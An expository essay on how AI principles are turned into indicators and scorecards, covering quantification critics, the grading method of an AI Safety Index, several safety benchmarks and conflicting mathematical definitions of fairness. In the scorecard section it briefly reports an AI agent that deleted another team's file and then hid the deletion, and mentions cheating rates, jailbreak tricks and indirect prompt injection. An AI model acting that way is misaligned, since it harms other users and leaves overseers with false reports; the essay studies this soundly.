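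Agarwal and colleagues also labeled the same texts under each definition and checked how well one definition's labels predicted another's. The results ranged from 0.12 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. So detailed definitions of the same word can classify the same texts quite differently. The study did not test whether any of the definitions led to better measurements.

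In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) went further and took a concept from definition to scores. They wanted to measure whether AI-generated pictures of culturally important objects were appropriate. They held online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants judged pictures, or descriptions of pictures, of objects such as guide canes and racing boats, and explained their reasons. The researchers turned these reasons into checklists. The guide cane checklist, for example, excludes wooden walking sticks because participants associated them with sighted people.

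The workshops produced knowledge that the researchers could not have got from a language model. When they asked GPT-4o to write a checklist for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, the checklist included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

A researcher then applied the participants' checklists by hand, and the results matched the majority opinion on more than 80 percent of the workshop pictures. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent test, because the checklists drew on the same opinions. They also had GPT-4o apply the checklists to 300 new pictures, and it agreed with a human annotator on 78 to 88 percent of them, depending on the object. Despite this overall agreement, GPT-4o made some serious errors. It accepted 17 percent of the pictures of the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, although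 the annotator had rejected them all. Newer models may do better, so this part of the loss is probably repairable.

The researchers also left highly contested features out of the checklists before GPT-4o used them, and kept the five to ten that participants agreed were essential. They omitted red reflective tape, for example, because participants disagreed about whether a cane with it was appropriate. Participants had disagreed with each other about 33 percent of the workshop pictures, but each final score is a yes or no.

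*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), is the largest recent attempt to measure AI's effects on users. They used an AI judge to score ten models on 809 metrics in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The metrics cover mental health, learning and sense of agency, among other things. Experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3 percent of cases. This is decent evidence that the judge can recognize the behaviors being measured, but it doesn't show that they are the right behaviors to measure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking: "how is the normative validity of a given construct established?"

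### What no validity test can settle

The main objection to relying on better measurement is that people disagree about what autonomy and fairness mean, often because they want different things, so whoever writes the definition settles part of the dispute. Researchers can concentrate on measuring "grade-school math" well because most people agree on what it means. A critic can add that tests of autonomy or fairness make the choice of definition look like a scientific result.

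Suppose a trial showed that users whose assistants refused to act as companions were less lonely a year later. Supporters of HumanAgencyBench might take this as evidence that refusing protects autonomy. Opponents could accept the finding but reply that it is about well-being, and that respecting autonomy means letting people choose a companion even if it is bad for them. Better data would not end this disagreement. Comparing measures may not help either if they all rest on the same assumption. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Scores that count arrests as crimes are likely to agree, because they all miss crimes that never lead to an arrest.

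Jacobs and Wallach accept much of this. They call fairness an essentially contested concept, and they think disputes over fairness formulas, some of which are incompatible, are really disputes about values. But they see this as a reason to write the definition down. When researchers argue about values in the language of mathematics, the people the system affects most have little chance of joining in.

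Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, show what a written definition might contain. They divide unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that should make no difference to who gets it, and the factors that can justify a difference. They designed this for generative AI, but it also suits the bank. The harm is a refused loan, race should make no difference, and a record of missed payments can justify a refusal. Postcodes are harder to place, because they may help predict repayment but may also reveal an applicant's race. Truong and colleagues say their framework does not resolve such disagreements, but it forces the bank to put postcodes on one list or the other, where an applicant or a regulator can see the choice and object to it.

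This improves on a choice that exists only in the bank's code, but it falls short of the original claim that better measurement can repair the losses. Careful researchers can repair a bad sample, an unreliable marker or a proxy like the cost of care, but when a definition is disputed, they can only make the dispute visible. The bank could publish its lists, hear every objection and keep using postcodes, because the method includes no rule about who decides.

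## The view that measuring a principle changes it

Critics of quantification, mostly historians, sociologists and anthropologists, think even a well-made indicator can change the principle it measures, because people adapt their conduct and ideas to the number others use to judge them. These critics care less about whether an indicator is accurate than about who wanted it, who defined it, and what people took the principle to mean afterwards.

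### Why institutions under suspicion turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter thinks organizations fall back on numbers and fixed rules when outsiders don't trust their judgment. His 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* questioned the common assumption that governments and professions adopted numbers because they had worked so well in the natural sciences, and he summarized his own explanation in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures could mislead investors unless a professional interpreted them. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in the accounts, and the accountants largely lost. Porter takes their dependence on rules as a sign of weakness, since a more trusted profession could have kept its discretion.

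His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely examined its calculations closely. Railroads and electricity companies did, because they saw public canals and dams as unfair competition. They sent representatives to hearings to question the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend a decision as a matter of judgment.

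Rival agencies caused even more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the larger benefit. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory results. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid a repeat, and the government increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

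Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because strangers can accept a figure without knowing the person who produced it. AI companies that promise safe or fair models are in much the same position as the Corps, since few outsiders know their staff or can assess their judgment. If Porter is right, companies and regulators will tend to prefer indicators that strangers can verify, even when other indicators capture more of the principle. One such indicator is the contact address that earned the bank its B for intelligible explanations.

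### Making unlike things comparable

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as comparing different things on a common metric. Averaging the bank's letters is an example, because it lets good record-keeping make up for poor access, although nobody has asked applicants how much record-keeping they would accept in exchange for seeing the information. Espeland and Stevens analyze commensuration as a form of power and study what is at stake when people say that two things cannot be compared. Espeland knew such a case from Arizona, where the federal government planned a dam that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell Yavapai's reservation. The Yavapai refused to treat the land as replaceable with money.

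Espeland and Stevens (2008), in *A Sociology of Quantification*, listed reactivity among the main features of quantification. Reactivity means that people change what they do because someone is measuring it, so the measurement affects what is being measured. A school ranking changes how schools behave, for example, while a thermometer has a negligible effect on the temperature it measures.

Comparison also requires leaving things out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) writes in *The Limits of Data* that "the cost is context." Planners can easily find figures on how a new overpass would speed up traffic and bring businesses downtown, but it is much harder to find figures on how it would change the character of the streets below. Nguyen worries about people who game the figures, but also about well-meaning officials who, in trying to be objective, overlook whatever nobody has counted.

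### Old data and old experts

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied indicators for more than a decade, according to *Exposing Indicators' Fragility* (Boggio, 2020), a tribute to her work. Her book *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) covers indicators of human rights, violence against women and sex trafficking. She found two kinds of inertia in how people make indicators. Designers build new indicators largely from existing data, usually collected for another purpose. People who worked on earlier indicators also have the most say in the design, so newcomers with a different idea of the problem have little influence. A new principle can therefore end up with an old meaning without anyone intending it.

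For the Millennium Development Goals, for example, the UN wanted indicators with well-established data sources. According to experts involved, this is why the goals left out the aims for democracy, media freedom and minority rights in the Millennium Declaration, the broader statement behind the goals. Merry concluded that people who set out to measure the world end up helping to "create the world they are measuring".

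### Incentives and the knowledge effect

*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) brought together 11 studies of the Millennium Development Goals, using a model from earlier sociological work on how indicators govern people. In this model, indicators set a standard that others can use to reward or penalize performance, which gives people an incentive to change what they do. Indicators also have a "knowledge effect", in which an indicator meant to reflect a concept ends up redefining it.

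When the bank uploads a technical file to improve its letter, it is responding to an incentive. The knowledge effect would come later, if the bank's staff, journalists and eventually its customers came to believe that transparency meant publishing such files. This could happen without anyone cheating, and it would be harder to reverse. A regulator can replace an indicator that rewards the wrong thing, but people who have learned the narrow meaning may not notice that anything is missing.

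The history of the Millennium Development Goals suggests how indicators can come to replace the principles they were meant to measure. The UN introduced the goals in 2001 to "harmonize reporting" on the Millennium Declaration. By 2005 it was telling governments to change their national poverty strategies to meet the targets on time. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues say that simplification, reification and abstraction, which are all part of quantification, contributed to the change.

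Simplifying a principle means keeping only part of it. In 1995, governments agreed on a broad program for gender equality. But the Millennium Development Goal indicators covered only education, paid work and seats in parliament, and equal numbers of girls and boys in school came to represent gender equality as a whole.

Reification means treating an idea as a thing that an instrument simply detects. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used AI benchmark that relies on a program called Perspective API to score how toxic a text is. Researchers adopted this score as the standard and built it into larger sets of tests, although others have found biases and conceptual flaws in it. In practice, a text then counts as toxic because the program gives it a high score.

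Abstraction removes a goal from local circumstances. The UN set its target of halving poverty by extending global trends, but people soon used it to judge individual countries. By one estimate, the average African country would have needed income growth of 7 percent per person a year for fifteen years to meet the target. Only five countries had managed that in the previous fifteen years. The official target made many African countries look like failures, but African countries did much better when researchers compared how fast each one was improving.

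### Who decides what the principle means

None of this explains why an organization chooses one meaning over another. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist in the tradition of social criticism that began in Frankfurt around 1930, argues that technical requirements never fully determine a design. Several designs would work, and people's choice between them reflects the values and interests that prevail around them. He calls the design features that reflect those values the technical code.

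By 2021, philosophers had applied this argument to AI ethics. A principle such as fairness also leaves several options open, and principles can conflict. A bank that respects privacy should collect less data about its applicants, but its duty not to lend to people who cannot repay is a reason to collect more. The bank cannot work out how much to collect from a definition of privacy. Its managers decide, and in most companies the options that look reasonable are the ones that don't reduce profit or slow work much. Giving the engineers a better metric will not help much if the company still judges its managers by the same results. This argument seems right about many companies, but it is hard to refute because one can explain almost any choice afterwards by the values that prevailed.

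Branford and Kraft examine power across the whole field of AI research, using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's five "faces of oppression". They find four of the five in benchmarking. Researchers at small labs work to raise scores, but large companies are best placed to turn the gains into products, which Branford and Kraft regard as exploitation. Researchers who lack computing power, or who work on languages that the popular tests leave out, are marginalized. Users are powerless because they have to take the scores on trust. The fourth is cultural imperialism, in which one group's outlook is treated as universal. Most of the popular benchmarks come from elite Western institutions, and several contain a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places.

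Branford and Kraft think the harm comes from many individually defensible decisions, and that nobody planned it. They think most researchers want good tests, but they call the injustice avoidable because the large labs could change the system and have not. They welcome more valid benchmarks but don't expect them to be enough while the people who decide how to evaluate AI also build it and benefit from its use. They want evaluations designed for particular places and uses, with a wide range of people able to contest their terms.

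"Oppression" is a strong word for a skilled researcher having to compete on someone else's test, and Branford and Kraft expect readers to find it contentious. They also say little about how a small lab would fare without public tests. A high score is one of the few ways an unknown team can prove that its model is good, and without such scores buyers would probably rely even more on famous names. The claim about who sets the terms is stronger because it doesn't depend on calling the result oppression.

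### Principles that people ought to keep arguing about

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that people who use them properly will keep disagreeing about what they require. His examples included democracy, art and social justice. He thought each side in these disputes can give good reasons, and that competition between them might help people understand the ideal better. Critics of indicators add that fixing one meaning of a contested principle ends a debate that ought to continue.

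Fair lending shows the harm this could do. In the 1960s many American lenders discounted a wife's income when a couple applied for a mortgage, because they assumed she would soon stop working. An indicator of fair lending designed in 1960 might well have measured whether lenders discounted every wife's income by the same amount. Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974, after women had campaigned against it.

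That is a good argument against indicators that nobody can revise, but a weaker one against having indicators at all. Banks have to approve or refuse loans while the debate goes on. Courts decide what fairness requires in every discrimination case, and people still argue about fairness. An indicator might also leave the debate open if people could change it easily. But changing an indicator means losing the comparison with earlier years, so statisticians have a legitimate reason to keep even a bad one.

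### Unmeasured principles and private judgment

Advocates of indicators can reply that someone always interprets a principle, whether or not anyone measures it. If the bank has no fairness indicator, its loan officers and programmers still decide what fairness requires, and usually nobody outside learns what they decided. An indicator lets others see and challenge at least part of that decision. The railroads could dispute the Corps's freight forecasts only because the Corps had to produce them.

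Porter himself accepts part of this reply. In *The Greatest Number*, a series of conversations that began in 2017, he and Florin discuss whether statistics weaken empathy for the people behind them. Porter warns against idealizing a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Those officials may respond to the suffering of people near them, he says, but the system is especially bad for people whom others see as different. He says strict rules enforce "a kind of equality", although he would still let professionals use some discretion in applying them.

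Numbers have also helped people with little power. Researchers needed statistics to expose the health-care software that passed over Black patients. AIDS activists used the MDG on global diseases to raise money and successfully lobbied for a further target on access to treatment. Nicoli Nattrass, who studied that goal for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, thinks the movement gave the goal its force, rather than the reverse. If so, the number was useful to people who had already organized. The companies that challenged the Corps's figures could also afford experts, whom a refused loan applicant usually can't pay for.

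### Which claims can be tested

Several of the critics' claims are empirical. Merry's is the easiest to check, since anyone can trace an indicator's data to its source and see how much is new. Porter's account predicts that organizations adopt strict indicators after coming under attack from outsiders. Researchers could test this by comparing what an AI company publishes before and after a scandal with what similar companies publish over the same period.

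If targets change incentives, budgets should change too. Of the aid that donors assigned to particular sectors, 1 percent went to HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases in 1995–2000 and 7 percent in 2007–2011. Agriculture's share fell from 7 to 5 percent, although hunger also had a target. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues found that the effects of the MDGs varied considerably, and that the hunger and employment targets made little difference. A target alone evidently doesn't create a strong incentive, and the HIV figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the goal and how much to activists, who had started earlier.

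The knowledge effect is harder to establish. The MDG studies compare what governments agreed in the 1990s with what followed, but they have no similar world without the goals for comparison, so ideas about development might have narrowed for other reasons. A better test may be possible with AI. Before some countries introduce a transparency label, researchers could ask engineers, regulators and members of the public in those countries and in others what transparency means, then ask again five years later. If the answers narrowed only in countries with the label, the critics would have good evidence that the label had changed the principle.

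Such a study could not show whether the change was a loss. Someone who thinks transparency should mean good documentation, and that its broader meanings were always too vague to be useful, would see the same answers as progress.

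## How AI scorecards combine indicators into a grade

Most people see AI indicators only after someone has combined them into a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good example to examine because the Institute publishes its method, its evidence and most of its scores. The Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

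### From 37 indicators to one letter

The Institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and Safety Frameworks (four) covers its published rules for handling the risks it finds. Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. Information Sharing (ten) ranges from technical disclosure to a company's position on safety laws. Current Harms (nine) includes benchmark results, protection of users' data, known incidents and military work.

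Some of these indicators combine several other measures. One of the four benchmark indicators in Current Harms is HELM Safety, from Stanford University. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built its first version from five existing benchmarks that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A model's answer to one test question is therefore combined with other results several times before it affects a company's overall grade.

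The staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies returned. They arranged the evidence by company and indicator and sent it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field against fixed standards, so all nine companies could pass or all could fail.

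Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Institute then converted the letters to points, as American schools do, with an A worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

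| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
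| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The Future of Life Institute rounds overall scores down when it converts them to letters, so Anthropic gets a C+ for 2.66, which is much closer to a B-. xAI failed by 0.05 points. OpenAI is so close to a boundary that the Institute's table gives it a C and the accompanying text a C+. A shorter web version of the scorecard has a grading key with whole letters only. If the same scores were rounded down to whole letters, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would fail too. Rounding to the nearest whole letter would instead give Anthropic a B and let xAI pass with a D. The number of failing companies, one of the Institute's main findings, could therefore be two, three or five depending on the rounding, even if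 no reviewer changed a grade.

### How much the weights matter

The Institute sets no weights within a domain, but it averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four for Existential Safety would count for about 4.2 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten for Information Sharing about 1.7 percent. Splitting one domain in two would change these percentages, even if nobody's view of what matters had changed.

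Such choices can change the lower half of the ranking. Converted to points, xAI's six letter grades average (0.7 + 0 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.45, behind both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI got an F in Current Harms, where the other two did best. If the Institute dropped that domain, xAI would pass both.

| Company | Average of all six letters | Average without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 |
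| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 |

These figures differ from the published ones because the Institute averages unrounded scores, which is also why Z.ai ranks just ahead of Alibaba Cloud. An F covers any score from 0 to just under 0.7, so we can't be sure from the letters alone that xAI would move up. If the Institute rounds domain scores down to a letter, as it does overall scores, the published totals imply that the average on the other five domains is 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI would therefore probably pass both, and certainly would if its unrounded score for Current Harms is below about 0.25.

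Someone who mainly wants to know how companies are preparing for more powerful models could reasonably give Current Harms less weight, and would then rank these three companies differently. Few people would drop the domain altogether, though. Reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in it after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce child sexual abuse material and fake nude images.

The top of the ranking depends much less on the weights. Anthropic has the highest letter grade, or ties for it, in every domain, so no set of weights applied to the letters could put another company ahead of it. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads Risk Assessment on unrounded scores, but that domain would need a very large weight to change the order. Meta would keep fourth place unless Current Harms counted for almost 40 percent of the total.

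The choice to average affects the grades more than the choice of weights. Under the minimum requirements that the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended for its label, each company would get its worst domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Averaging preserves more of the differences between companies, but it also lets a company make up for a weak plan to control advanced AI by publishing more about its current products, point for point when the domains have equal weights.

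A scorecard that gives an overall grade has to set how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another, and it is hard to say what the right amount would be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in privacy made systems less fair and gains in safety made them less accurate, and says there is no framework for such trade-offs.

Within domains, reviewers are free to consider a company's conduct as well as its written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. A fixed formula might have given Meta full credit for the document. However, reviewers can also apply a concern unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, yet according to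 the Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. The Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that one gave an A and another an F.

### Safe models and responsible governments

Other scorecards grade models instead of companies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on December 1, 2026. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the firm counts a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones on similar subjects. The firm combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

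The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This is a sensible way to avoid disputed definitions, but bias and privacy are among the concerns that AI guidelines mention most. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a high safety score for a model that treats some groups of users worse than others.

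Artificial Analysis combines the two rates in an average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, because the harms are serious. Suppose one model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 85 percent and answers 95 percent. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 90 to 82.5. If refusing harmful requests counts for three quarters of the score, the first model scores higher, 88.75 to 87.5. A developer whose customers complain about needless refusals might still prefer the second model.

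The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs models with public weights locally, without any separate safety filter. This imitates what a determined attacker could do with each. As a result, some scores describe only a model, while others describe a model together with its developer's filters.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on the same day, has no overall grade on its main page. Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks and reports a separate rate for each. The benchmarks cover nine risk areas, four of which the company calls catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4 percent of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded, as did 2.9 percent of those involving biological weapons. With Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7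 and 6.2 percent.

One of the benchmarks, from Gray Swan, gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A test of refusals would miss this behavior because nobody had asked for anything harmful.

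Because Gray Swan keeps its results separate, users can pick the ones that matter for their purpose, but they also have to decide how to weight them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat least, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company choosing an agent to process email from strangers might reasonably give the second result more weight.

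The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, in 2024, graded governments in 138 countries on 19 topics, such as children's rights, data protection and public procurement. For each topic, researchers looked for government rules, government action, and work by universities, companies and civil society. "Responsible" here means roughly that a country has laws and institutions and is using them. A country with the right rules and programs could score well even if its welfare office used software that wrongly cut off people's benefits.

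### Whether the scorecards agree

If these scorecards measure related things, they should rank companies similarly. Two more scorecards help test this. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives preliminary letter grades to models from early 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested one model from each of four companies, all of which also appear in the AI Safety Index, EuroSafeAI's grades and Gray Swan's cheating test.

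| Company | AI Safety Index | EuroSafeAI, best model | FAR.AI, safeguards | Gray Swan, cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | A (81) | Held | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | B (76) | Held | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | C | B (73) | Broke | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | F | B (71) | Broke | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The columns rank the companies in very similar orders. No column puts Google ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI, and none puts xAI ahead of any of the others. Only Anthropic and OpenAI change places. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* gave a consistent assessment of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, which led on most tests of capability but "trails other frontier systems in safety". This agreement is some evidence that the scorecards measure something in common, but four companies are very few, and two random orderings of them would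 match one time in 24.

Choosing different models would weaken the agreement. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, so a table of each company's worst model would put Google below xAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, more than three times as often as the company's two best models. Small gaps between scores are also unreliable. According to Faisal, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, almost reaching Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0 percent.

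The scorecards agree much less about how good the companies are. EuroSafeAI gives a B to models from xAI and DeepSeek, while the Future of Life Institute fails both companies. This is partly because of how EuroSafeAI calculates its grades. Its overall score is the average of three component scores, and all of the top 15 models scored at least 87 out of 100 on one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Grok 4.20 by 74 to 53 on another component, but only by 81 to 71 overall. Averaging in a test that nearly every model passes makes the models look more alike, and the wide range of scores that earn a B hides most of the remaining difference.

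### First place with a C+

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks are among the Index's indicators, organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported on it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. Signers include Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute that ranks Anthropic first, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

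The two verdicts are closer than they look. Several of the Index's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers made much the same criticisms as the statement's organizers, but these mainly affected two of the Index's six domains. Anthropic got a D+ for Existential Safety and a B- for Safety Frameworks, which was still the best grade in that domain. Its better grades in other domains raised its average. The statement treats racing ahead as something that good whistleblowing rules can't offset, which amounts to setting a minimum requirement.

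First place also means only that the other eight companies did worse. Anthropic got 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, and the Institute says even the strongest companies are far from adequate. Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Readers can easily mistake "safest" for "safe". Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, then turns to reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Krishan presents this as a contradiction, which it is if "safest" means "safe". The reviewers knew about the reported link and criticized it, but Anthropic still came first.

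### The defence that they answer different questions

Publishers of scorecards can reply that their results don't need to match because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute assesses how responsibly a company behaves, Artificial Analysis tests what a model will refuse, and Gray Swan tests, among other things, whether an agent does its job honestly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) takes this view, calling the AI Safety Index "more useful as a vendor-governance benchmark than a product ranking". On this view, DeepSeek can deserve both its grades, because its models may respond acceptably in tests even though the company has published no safety framework.

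This is largely right, and it explains why a hospital choosing software and a legislator drafting a law might need different scorecards. But it can also be used to excuse any disagreement between scorecards. To make it testable, publishers would have to say beforehand which other results should match theirs. For example, FAR.AI and Gray Swan both try to break through safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, so conflicting results would be a real problem. So far their results don't conflict for the two companies whose rates Gray Swan shows on its main page. FAR.AI broke through the safeguards on Google's model but not OpenAI's, and about four months later, Gray Swan's test got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newer model less often than those on Google's.

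The defence also depends on readers knowing what a scorecard measures, and the names don't help much. Two of these scorecards are called safety indexes, but one grades companies partly on their whistleblowing policies and the other grades models on refusals. Artificial Analysis openly explains its index's narrow scope, but a buyer who sees the score in an advertisement probably won't read the explanation. The name "refusal index" would be less impressive, but it would make clear that the buyer needs to look elsewhere for evidence about bias, privacy or agents that delete other people's files.

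## Whether one formula can stand for fairness

Researchers have put more work into defining fairness mathematically than into defining any other AI principle. A bank or a court can now choose among many definitions that are precise enough to check. But several of the best-known definitions conflict, so an organization that meets one of them will usually fail another.

### Three definitions

Suppose the bank's loan model flags applicants who seem likely to default, and the bank refuses everyone the model flags. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B. The definitions below all use the same information about each applicant: her group, whether the model flagged her, and whether she would have defaulted. (A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in practice it has to estimate this.)

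Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the bank to refuse the same share of each group. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "among":

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The moral idea behind the formula is that belonging to a group should not affect anyone's chances, and that a large gap in outcomes is itself a sign that something has gone wrong. This appeals to people who distrust the records behind the predictions, because the formula does not depend on who repays. For the same reason, a bank could satisfy it by refusing careful borrowers in one group and reckless ones in the other.

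Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the term error rate balance for a requirement that the model's mistakes fall equally on both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good borrowers whom the model flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom it misses:

FPR = P(flagged | would repay)

FNR = P(not flagged | would default)

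Each rate must be the same in groups A and B. The idea is that someone who would have repaid deserves the same protection from a wrongful refusal, whichever group she belongs to.

Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, concerns only the people the model flags. The share of them who would really have defaulted is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it has to be the same in both groups:

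PPV = P(would default | flagged)

The idea here is that a flag should be equally strong evidence of default whichever group an applicant belongs to. If 80 percent of flagged applicants in one group would have defaulted but only 50 percent in the other, the bank would be refusing people in the second group on much weaker evidence.

### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova used simple arithmetic to show why even a good model usually can't satisfy all of these requirements together, though each sounds reasonable.

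Take a group of N applicants and call the share who would default p, the base rate. The group contains pN defaulters, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of good borrowers whom the model flags. Dividing that by all the good borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

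If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table below shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants. The base rates are far higher than a real bank would tolerate, but they keep the numbers simple.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
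| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged, with FNR = 0.2 | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged, with PPV = 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of the whole group refused | 50% | 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The bank also fails demographic parity by a wide margin.

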